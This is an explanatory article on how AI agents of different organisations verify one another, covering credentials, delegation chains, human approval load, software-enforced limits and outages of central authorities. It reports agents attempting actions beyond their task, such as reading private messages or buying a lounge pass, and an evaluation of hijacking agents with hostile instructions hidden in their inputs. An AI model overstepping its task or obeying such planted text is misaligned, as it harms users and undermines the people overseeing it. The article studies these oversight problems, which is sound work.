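# Trust and verification among autonomous AI agents across organisations and jurisdictions

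## What agents need to know about one another

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions in a loop, with little or no human review of each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, which does the planning, with software that turns the model's output into actions such as sending a message or placing an order. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. When it deals with another organisation, its counterparty is the agent on the other side or the organisation behind that agent. Neither side can inspect the other's systems or give it orders. Research on trust and verification among agents covers what each side can find out about the other before relying on it, who supplies that information, and who bears the loss when the information is wrong. Another question throughout the field is whether anyone can govern such dealings,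 once they go on continuously and across borders, without slowing them all down or handing control to a middleman.

### A purchase that passed both checks

Mallik Tatipamula of the telecoms company Ericsson, the venture investor David Attermann and Vinton Cerf, co-designer of the internet's TCP/IP protocols, describe one such dealing in *From Distributed Intelligence to Verifiable Responsibility*, a 2026 post for the Association for Computing Machinery. A multinational manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that buys components from dozens of suppliers and shifts orders between them as prices, stock and delivery times change. Each supplier's agent negotiates terms, confirms stock and commits to delivery. During a supply disruption, the manufacturer's agent needs a substitute for a regulated component and finds one at a supplier in another country, whose agent offers to ship at once. Both systems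 treat the deal as valid because the supplier has the stock and the purchasing agent has the budget. But the substitute violates the manufacturer's compliance policy and the regulations of the market where the product will end up. Compliance staff find out through an audit, when the component is already in transit and the order has triggered downstream production commitments.

The case is hypothetical, and the authors name no component or law. Its use is that it pulls apart five questions which a human buyer would often settle together:

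1. Who is acting? The supplier needs to know which agent placed the order, and whether it is the same agent that placed the last one.
2. For whom? An order binds somebody only if a principal stands behind it.
3. With what permission? A principal may let its agent buy, but only up to some sum or from some suppliers.
4. Under which rules? Company policy, contracts and the law of every country involved may all apply.
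5. Who answers for it? Someone has to pay for the recall.

Both systems could answer the third question, at least about the budget, but neither could answer the fourth. Perfect proof of identity on both sides would not have stopped the shipment. The manufacturer could have addressed part of the failure on its own by building its compliance policy into its agent's purchasing rules. The foreign regulations are harder to handle because each side may know only some of the relevant facts.

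The second and fifth questions are similar but distinct, because software cannot be sued. Since agents are not legal entities, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The link need not be public, since a trusted party could hold the name and release it only for legal action. Identity binding gives counterparties a way to seek redress and makes it harder for one party to pose as many independent ones (a Sybil attack). Knowing the principal still does not settle who pays. Chan and colleagues point out that the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them might each bear some responsibility.

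Regulators have begun to answer the fifth question for the companies that deploy agents. Karen Croxson of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority stressed that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, as reported in *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators. Responsibility is less clear for the companies that build the underlying models, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in their liability remain. Rules on responsibility also help little if nobody can trace the action. At a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because current login and logging practices presume an identifiable human behind each online action.

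### Trust, signatures, credentials and delegation

Trusting a counterparty means relying on its conduct without being able to control it. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people have in friends, from social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability and lets strangers do business. Dealings between agents require social trust. A counterparty is trustworthy if it behaves as others rely on it to behave. Trust and trustworthiness can differ, since a buyer may trust a supplier that is about to cheat or turn away one that would have delivered on time.

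Verification means checking evidence for a specific claim, which reduces the need for trust but seldom removes it. The manufacturer can verify that the supplier's agent is authorised to sign contracts, but must still trust the supplier to ship the right part. Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf say they want to formalise and distribute trust rather than eliminate it. That position is easier to defend than the one they seem to take elsewhere in the same post, that verification can replace trust by turning it into "a verifiable property of interaction".

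Most of the evidence rests on digital signatures. The operator of an agent generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign an order, the agent runs the text and the private key through a procedure that outputs a long number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the text. If someone changes even one digit of the order, the test fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A passed test proves only that whoever controlled the private key signed exactly this text. It does not prove that the text is true, that the key was not stolen, or that the agent was not tricked by a hostile message. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes one kind of signed statement as evidence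 rather than a guarantee, and notes that its meaning depends partly on how well the signing key is protected.

A key has no name attached, so a credential supplies one. A credential is a digitally signed statement about an agent or principal that others can check, for example that the holder of a certain public key is the purchasing agent of a certain manufacturer until Friday. The signer is an authority, which here means any body whose statements about agents others accept. A thief could copy the credential, so the checker also sends the agent a fresh random number to sign, which only the holder of the matching private key can do. SPRITE+'s *Agent for Good*, a research project led from Loughborough University, plans a credential of this sort called the "Digital Agent Passport", which would record an agent's identity, its permissions and the authority that granted them.

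Delegation is the passing of some of one's permission to act to another agent, usually within limits. Suppose a company lets its purchasing department spend up to €1 million an order on electronics. The department lets an agent spend up to €50,000 an order with approved suppliers, and that agent hands part of the work to a second agent with a limit of €2,000. Each step can take the form of a signed statement, and together the statements form a chain. If *S*ᵢ is the set of actions that step *i* allows, the last agent in a chain of *n* steps may do only what every step allows:

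*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

So the second agent may commit at most €2,000, only on electronics and only with approved suppliers, even if its own credential mentions only the sum. A careful counterparty starts with the company and works down the chain, checking that every signature is valid, that each grant comes from the party that received the previous one, and that no grant has expired or been withdrawn. These checks deal well with the second and third questions but help much less with the fourth, because permission to buy electronics does not show which electronics are lawful in each jurisdiction.

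### The argument against central trust

Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf generalise from a small case to argue that each of the usual ways of establishing trust depends on a condition that agents no longer meet.

Institutional review works only if actions are discrete and fairly infrequent, so that administrators can settle disputes over access and people can step in after an error. A single authority requires a single point of decision, and agreements arranged in advance require stable relationships between the participants. None of these conditions holds for agents that act continuously, form new relationships as they go, and cross the borders of organisations and countries. If trust remains centralised, either agents must wait for human decisions, which makes the centre a bottleneck, or a platform must authorise every interaction at machine speed, which gives its owner the power to admit,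 exclude, charge or watch everyone.

The post contains no measurements, so its claim remains to be tested. Some of the premises are stronger than others, and the first has independent support. IST's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* also describes existing governance models as built around human users, discrete transactions and fairly static software. CircleID's *From Human Trust to Machine Cryptography* observes that when one vendor's agent passes a job to another's, nobody is at a screen to click "approve" or has time to read the contract. This implies that people cannot review every action, but they might still review the few that matter most, or approve an agent once without reviewing each of its actions.

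The second premise is in tension with an earlier post by two of the same authors, Tatipamula and Cerf. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, praised ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and the regional registries that allocate network addresses, and called for similar neutral registries for agent IDs. Such a registry keeps an authoritative list, but computers do not need its approval each time they exchange data. The two posts are consistent if central bodies issue names and credentials while others do the checking. In that case, the objection applies only to an authority that must approve each interaction, not to central authority in general.

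Aviation gives a reason to doubt the third. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses the example to show how a shared agreement supports dealings across borders. The parties arranged the agreement in advance, yet it covers an airline and an airport that have never dealt with each other. Each member needs a stable relationship only with the framework.

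Attermann and Cerf propose that agents check identity, permission and compliance themselves, at each interaction and against shared rules. They liken this to internet routing, where applications need not trust every network operator along the path. The comparison fits identity and permission better than legality. A computer can test whether a message arrived intact, but whether a component is lawful in a given market can depend on facts and legal interpretations that neither agent has. Both also have a professional interest in this approach. Attermann is an investor whose work focuses on cryptographic trust layers for agents, and Cerf, after leaving Google in July 2026, joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, a group building an open identity layer for agents, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*.

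### Three tiers of governance

How far the argument applies depends on what the two sides already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds both agents in any interaction.

| Tier | Common rules | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Provenance: the organisation chose and set up the agents itself | A company's internal IT help desk |
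| Federated | Several organisations accept one framework, which they agree among themselves or a mediator sets | Mediated by the framework | Rival sellers' pricing agents on one marketplace |
| Open | No central governing body; at most, voluntary shared standards | Verified or absent | Agents that meet unknown counterparties on the public internet |

An organisation's tier depends on where it lets its agents operate, not on its technical ability. Each tier adds risks to those of the previous one and gives the operator less control. Within one company, the operator can change or stop any agent. In a federation, it can change or stop only its own agents, and it cannot by itself reverse a commitment made between organisations. In the open tier, counterparties distrust one another by default.

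The procurement case could fall in either of the upper two. Under a standing agreement with the foreign supplier, the framework could specify what counts as an approved substitute and who pays for a mistake. If the agent found the supplier that morning, no such agreement exists, and the manufacturer can rely only on what it can check on the spot. The premise about stable relationships is strongest in this second case and weaker wherever both companies could have joined the same federation beforehand.

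### How often agents of different organisations meet

Such meetings were still uncommon in 2026, at least between agents built on language models. In the middle of that year, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside a single organisation. Companies had several agents but did not connect them, except in special cases such as coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation intentionally link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

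When an agent deals with another organisation, the other side is usually a person. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate for Walmart, within set limits, with suppliers' human negotiators. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, mostly with human carriers. Software routinely deals with other software only in narrower markets. Advertising systems bid against each other in auctions that clear in milliseconds, and retailers' pricing systems respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. These programs mostly choose a bid or a price under a marketplace's fixed rules, which is very different from negotiating the purchase of a regulated part.

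Surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that businesses are cautious about agents, though none of the figures here covers dealings between two agents. In July, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. In the autumn, PYMNTS's *B2B Payments 2026* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of businesses had not automated payments to suppliers. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, surveyed organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The fall may partly reflect who answered, and the question concerned companies' internal systems. Online shops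 were more divided, and four in ten had no plans to use commerce agents, according to figures from the German retail institute EHI in iBusiness' *Anteil der Shops, die planen Agenten für Agentic Commerce zu verwenden* (2026).

Consumers may bring about such dealings sooner than companies do. A person can install a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw without approval from a risk department, and Reid and colleagues found that these agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. A company's service agent can therefore end up talking to an outside agent even if the company never decided to deal with one. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published by the DRCF's four UK regulators on 30 October 2026, sets out how existing law applies to such personal agents.

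## Institutional approval before an agent acts

An institution, which may be the agent's own principal or an outside regulator, can give three kinds of approval. It can approve the whole system before release, as an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft type. It can approve individual actions, as a manager signs every purchase order. Or it can approve limits and let the agent do anything within them, as with the purchasing agent's limit of €50,000 an order.

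Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf's objection to institutional review applies fully only to the approval of single actions. Approving a system or a set of limits takes about as much work whether the agent then acts ten times or ten million times. The weak points of this broader kind of approval are change and measurement rather than speed.

### Counting the reviewers

Suppose that agents submit λ actions a minute for approval and that a reviewer spends *s* minutes on each, on average. Every minute then brings λ*s* minutes of work, so on average at least λ*s* reviewers must be busy at once. With *c* reviewers, the queue stays under control only if

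*c* > λ*s*

If *c* equals λ*s* and actions arrive at random, the queue still grows without limit, because reviewers cannot make up for time spent idle.

If 100 agents each take one consequential action a minute and each review takes two minutes, the agents create 200 minutes of review work every minute (λ*s* = 200), so the institution needs more than 200 reviewers. Staffing 200 desks around the clock takes 840 people working 40-hour weeks. These figures apply only if agents carry on with other work while they wait. An agent that stops for each approval completes one action every three minutes. The 100 agents would then keep only about 67 reviewers busy, but they would lose two-thirds of their speed.

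An institution can cut the load by sending only some actions to people. If a rule escalates 1% of them, λ*s* falls to 2 and three reviewers suffice. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, an escalated action waits about 53 seconds on average for a free reviewer, and a fourth reviewer cuts the wait to about 10 seconds. Staffing is now easy, but everything depends on the rule that selects the 1%. If it escalates a share *d* of the harmful actions, and reviewers reject a share *r* of the harmful actions they see, the share of harmful actions stopped is

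*d* × *r*

If a rule misses one harmful action in ten, the result cannot exceed 90%, however many reviewers the institution hires. How close it gets to 90% depends on *r*.

### How carefully people approve

The staffing formula treats the review time as fixed, but reviewers under pressure can shorten it. Twenty reviewers can get through 100 actions a minute if they spend 12 seconds on each. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, calls the result "consent fatigue". In one of its examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget to get more clicks. Within seconds, the agent turns this into hundreds of steps, such as pausing campaigns, changing bids and moving funds. If every step needs consent, the analyst starts approving by reflex, and the extra prompts make the company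 less secure.

The white paper contains no measurements, but Anthropic has since published some for its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That proves little, since most commands are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless.

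Choosing better which actions people review does not fix careless approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise the same simulated day, in which an agent tried 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and escalated ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. *d* was therefore 1, the best possible value, but this group blocked only 54% of the seven.

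Part of the problem is that approval prompts don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Yan's study described actions plainly ("Buy a $25 airport lounge pass"), which may be one reason its participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did.

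People also seem to review whole plans more carefully than individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that users read the plans. An institution that wants human judgement may get more of it by asking people to approve the plan rather than each step.

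A program that asks for approval should also be careful about learning from past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. A program that learned from tired users which prompts to skip would keep skipping them even when those users were paying attention again.

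### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval becomes meaningless when decisions arrive above a certain rate. They compare *G*, the rate at which decisions come up for approval, with *H*, the rate at which a person can verify them well enough to answer for them. While *G* stays at or below *H*, the reviewer can examine each decision. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a large enough factor, the reviewer has too little time to understand each one and relies on indirect evidence, such as a passed automated test. The records look the same in both cases because they show only that somebody approved.

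They call the outcome a responsibility vacuum and define it for a decision *D* as follows, where *E* ranges over every person or body involved:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E* ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A decision can take effect without anyone having both the formal right to make it and the ability to understand it, even if no one breaks a rule. After an accident, the reviewer might point to tests that turn out to rely on the agent's own statement that it had finished the job.

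Their most surprising claim is that more automated checks can make this worse. Each new check gives the reviewer another quick signal but no more time. Reviewers shift their attention from the work to the signals and gradually lose the habit of examining the work. So *H* falls and the gap widens, even as the organisation believes it has added a safeguard.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, and their conceptual argument depends on people still having to approve every decision. If automated checks settle the routine cases and pass only 1% to reviewers, *G* falls a hundredfold and reviewers may regain the time to think. Anthropic's experiment also shows that an automated check can stop dangerous commands far more often than people do. That result does not refute Romanchuk and Bondar's argument about responsibility, because a classifier can lower the error rate and block most of the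 harm while nobody understands the actions it lets through.

When agents act faster than people can review their actions, an organisation can slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, make someone accountable for whole batches of actions or for the system, or let software decide and accept liability for the results. The UK's competition authority holds that businesses are responsible for what their agents do. If so, a company gains no legal protection by having an employee click "approve" on actions the employee cannot follow.

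### Approving a system that keeps changing

Approval before release avoids the queue, because one review covers every later action. The United States moved towards this in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A company that deals with an agent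 built on such a model therefore cannot easily find out what officials tested.

Even a thorough test of the model would cover only one part of the agent. The manufacturer in the procurement case would add instructions, connect the model to its ordering system and let it deal with suppliers whom the government's testers never saw. Approval at release is evidence about one combination of model, tools and counterparties, and changing any of the three can change what the agent does. Reid and colleagues add that some failures arise only when agents interact, so testing each agent alone would miss them. They want organisations to evaluate systems at deployment and continuously afterwards.

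Testing has a statistical limit too. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate *p* could still be fairly high. Setting the chance of *n* passes in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

as the upper end of what the tests leave plausible. Trajectory Labs, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents with hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models that used the automated check. If the attempts were independent, the success rate could still be about 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, there were in effect only 72 tests, and the figure rises to about 4%. Either bound covers only attacks like those tested, on the versions tested. The evaluators used the software available on 17 July 2026. By the time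 Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had already replaced the review component in the rival product.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same difficulty with medical devices that contain AI, and has a partial solution. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan sets out the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that other modifications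 can still require a new application.

A similar plan for a purchasing agent might let the operator install a newer model if it passes a fixed set of tests, but require fresh approval before the agent can sign long-term contracts. This approach suits changes the operator makes itself. It helps much less with changes to counterparties' agents, because a supplier can replace its agent without notice, and the manufacturer cannot list that change in advance.

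### Limits that software enforces

Stock trading shows how limits can work on actions that are far too fast for human review. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires controls that examine every order before it reaches the market. In simplified form, the broker's software does the following:

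1. It rejects an order whose price or size is outside set bounds, or which looks like a duplicate.
2. It adds the order to the customer's running total and to the broker's own exposure, and rejects it if a total would exceed a pre-set threshold.
3. It rejects an order that fails a legal condition, for example because the customer may not trade that security.

If *E* is the exposure so far, *v* the value of the new order and *L* the limit, the second step passes the order only if

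*E* + *v* ≤ *L*

People set *L*, and software applies it at any speed. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker's checks on an order must be automatic unless it handles the order entirely by hand. The broker must be able to justify its thresholds and must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) also requires the broker, with limited exceptions, to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. Exchanges' circuit breakers, by contrast, pause trading after prices have moved.

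Knight Capital, a large US broker, was subject to the rule when it lost over $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In late July 2012, a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on to do this and had not retested the function. On 1 August, the new software's signal activated the old function, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

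Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software stopped orders when the account reached it. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have taken effect almost immediately. Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When technicians stepped in, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

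The case supports automatic limits but counts against the way Knight approved them. Its compliance department had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had not asked what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012. Trying to send an oversized batch of orders on a test system would probably have revealed more than the paperwork did. The SEC fined Knight $12 million. Some firms still neglect the rule's basic duties. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a review by the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that let an exchange choose their thresholds or failed to document the annual review.

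### Totals, categories and the temptation to ask

Agents in other businesses also need limits on their combined spending. A hundred agents that may each spend €50,000 an order, at one order a minute, could commit €5 million every minute without breaking a rule. The business can make every agent consult a shared counter before it spends, but the counter becomes a small bottleneck and a single point of failure. Alternatively, it can divide the total beforehand. With a daily budget of €1 million, each of the 100 agents gets €10,000 and can check its own spending, but none can place a €50,000 order, even if the others have money left over. Brokers face the same problem when they trade on several exchanges through separate control systems, and the SEC's staff expect them to coordinate those systems.

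Software can easily count money, but to enforce a limit such as "never disclose private information" it must recognise what an action does. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. In a simulation where users forbade one category at a time, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower, but Yan did not test tools with intentionally misleading descriptions. Limits also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which confine an agent's tools to an isolated environment, as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability.

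People may also put off decisions when asked to set limits in advance. In a third group in Yan's experiment, 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four categories of action before the simulated day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They therefore had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. The group blocked only 40% of unauthorised actions, a smaller share than the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan recruited some members of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, the result suggests that an institution gains little from setting limits if most of them only lead to another request for approval.

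### What approval would have done for the regulated component

In the procurement case, the substitute part would have passed a spending limit because it was within budget. Early government access to the model would not have helped either, since it happens long before anyone knows which part the agent will buy. A human reviewer with two minutes might have noticed the problem, but only if the order reached them and included more than a price and a part number. The most promising control is a list of permitted parts for each market, which software could check at any speed, much as a broker's software blocks restricted securities.

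Approval of systems and limits can therefore keep up with fast agents, but approval of single actions works only for the few that a good rule selects. Someone must still compile the list of parts and keep it current. An agent can also make a bad purchase from the list, which does not show whether the supplier will deliver what it promises. The manufacturer's internal approval gives the supplier nothing to rely on, since the supplier cannot see the limits or tell whether software enforces them. For that assurance, the supplier needs a statement from someone both companies accept.

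## A single authority that vouches for every agent

A single authority could vouch for every agent. It would check who is responsible for each one and record the result in a signed credential that every counterparty would accept. Two companies that had never heard of each other could then do business immediately, provided both relied on the same authority.

### From application to accepted order

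In the procurement case, the process might run as follows:

1. The manufacturer proves its identity to the authority, for example with its company registration and a director's signature, and states what its purchasing agent may do.
2. The agent's software generates a pair of keys and sends the authority the public one.
3. The authority signs a credential that contains the public key, the manufacturer's name, the agent's permissions and an expiry date.
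4. The agent sends the credential to the supplier with its order and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The supplier's software checks the credential and accepts or refuses the order.

The supplier can do the last step offline or online. For an offline check, its software already holds the authority's public key and tests the signature and expiry date, usually in under a millisecond. This works even when the authority's systems are down. But the credential reflects what the authority knew when it signed, and the manufacturer may have shut the agent down since.

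In an online check, the supplier's software queries the authority and waits for an answer based on the authority's current records, so it catches withdrawn credentials. The authority can also keep a running total of an agent's spending across suppliers, which is not possible with offline checks.

### The price of asking every time

If *n* interactions follow one another and each waits *t* seconds for the authority's check, the checks add *n* × *t* seconds. Twenty interactions with a 150-millisecond check each take three seconds longer in total. For an agent that spends five seconds planning each step, this adds 3%. An advertising auction that clears in milliseconds could not wait for one such check. Agents can run unrelated checks in parallel, so that twenty take about as long as one, but this doesn't help when each interaction depends on the result of the one before.

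Availability is a bigger problem. An authority that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours), and during those hours online checks fail for everyone. If a deal needs answers from *k* such authorities that fail independently, all of them are up 0.999ᵏ of the time. With five authorities, at least one is down for about 44 hours a year.

Those hours can come in long stretches. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an event at Amazon's cloud business that ran from 11:48 pm on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day, with three separate periods of impact. The event affected most services in AWS's most popular region, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025).

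Offline checks continue during an outage, but agents cannot get new credentials or renew old ones. Suppose credentials last for a time *L*, agents renew them at age *r*, and renewals are spread evenly. By the end of an outage of length *D*, the share of agents whose credentials have lapsed is

(*D* − (*L* − *r*)) / *r*

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For an outage of 12 hours, this gives:

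| Credential lasts | Agents renew after | Share lapsed after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | None |
| 24 hours | 16 hours | 25% |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | All |

Short credential lifetimes limit how long a counterparty might accept a withdrawn credential, but they also make offline checks depend on the authority almost as much as online checks do.

### Three failures, two of them felt everywhere

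Google's cloud has a component close to an online authority. Its Service Control system authorises every request that customers' software sends to Google's programming interfaces, as the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) explains. On 12 June 2025 a policy change triggered faulty code in that system, making it crash repeatedly. Google had taken the precaution of releasing the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a policy change of this kind, so the rollout never tested it, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). The outage was global and lasted three hours, according to Google's preliminary account, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Most regions recovered within two hours, after Google bypassed the check.

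The failure also spread to other companies. People could not use their Google accounts to sign in to Spotify or Fitbit, ThousandEyes reports, and a Cloudflare service that stored data with Google failed too, along with services that relied on Cloudflare. If an authority and its backup are each up 99.9% of the time, and either can answer, both would be down together for only about half a minute a year if their failures were independent. That estimate does not hold if both rent servers from the same cloud company, because one outage could take down both.

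Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, also failed on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed across the network. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage began at 11:20 UTC, traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, and every system was restored by 17:06. The company calls it its worst outage since 2019. Millions of users saw error messages, and the affected sites included ChatGPT and X, according to Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025).

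According to Cloudflare, most users could not newly log in through Access, a product companies use to log staff in to internal applications, until it put a bypass in place at 13:05. People who had already logged in could carry on working because their earlier approval was still valid, much as an agent's credential is in an offline check.

Few people noticed the third failure. Let's Encrypt is the largest issuer of the certificates that secure websites, and 60.7% of all websites use it, according to W3Techs (2026). Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026) reports in its status updates that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026 and resumed at 21:03. Requests for new certificates and renewals failed in the meantime. Sites that already had a valid certificate kept working because a visitor's browser does not contact Let's Encrypt on each visit, as the website-management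 company mysites.guru (2026) explains. Most sites renew a 90-day certificate after 60 days, so they still had about a month before it expired.

An authority can therefore be a single point of failure for issuing credentials but not for using them. Operators of online checks can also reduce the damage from an outage by letting requests through when the check itself stops working. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open" in this way, according to its report as copied by its customer Ventrata. That may be reasonable for a quota, but for agents it would create a loophole, because a thief could get a withdrawn credential accepted by blocking the supplier's query to the authority. The supplier could close the loophole by refusing all orders when it gets no answer from the authority, but then every outage would stop trade.

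### A central check can be fast

Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf regard central verification as a bottleneck. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in audits of AI systems, and adds that a central auditor is a single point of failure. But the bottleneck in *TRUST* arises because AI models produce long, branching chains of reasoning that people cannot feasibly check by hand. Spreading that work over many auditors shares the load but does not make any single judgement quicker.

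Routine central checks can be very fast. When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, whose software approves or declines it while the customer waits. Stock exchanges also match orders centrally, and during Knight Capital's trading failure the market executed nearly 1,500 trades a second for that one broker.

Web certificates provide a better measurement of the load on a central authority. Until 2025, browsers could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether Let's Encrypt had withdrawn a certificate. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its height, or more than 140,000 a second. A delivery network took most of that load, and about 15,000 requests a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. Such a network can store an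 answer like "this certificate is still valid" and reuse it thousands of times. It can't reuse an answer about an agent's remaining budget, which changes with every order, so an authority that also kept running totals would have a harder job.

Let's Encrypt nevertheless shut the service down in August 2025, mainly to protect privacy. Every query showed the authority which website someone at a given internet address was visiting. Queries about agents would show it who was buying from whom. Cost was another reason, and the benefit was small. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) observes that browsers either skipped the check or ran it in a way that added no security. The web's experience therefore counts against online checks, though speed was not the problem.

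Judging unfamiliar cases is the slow part. A bank can approve a card payment quickly because it vetted the customer when it opened the account and has already decided which payments look suspicious. An authority for agents would have to decide whether a newly registered foreign company is genuine and whether the applicant may act for it. Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates on its busiest days without human review, because software can do the checks. If each certificate took a person one minute, the work would need almost 21,000 people working eight-hour days.

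### Any authority, any website

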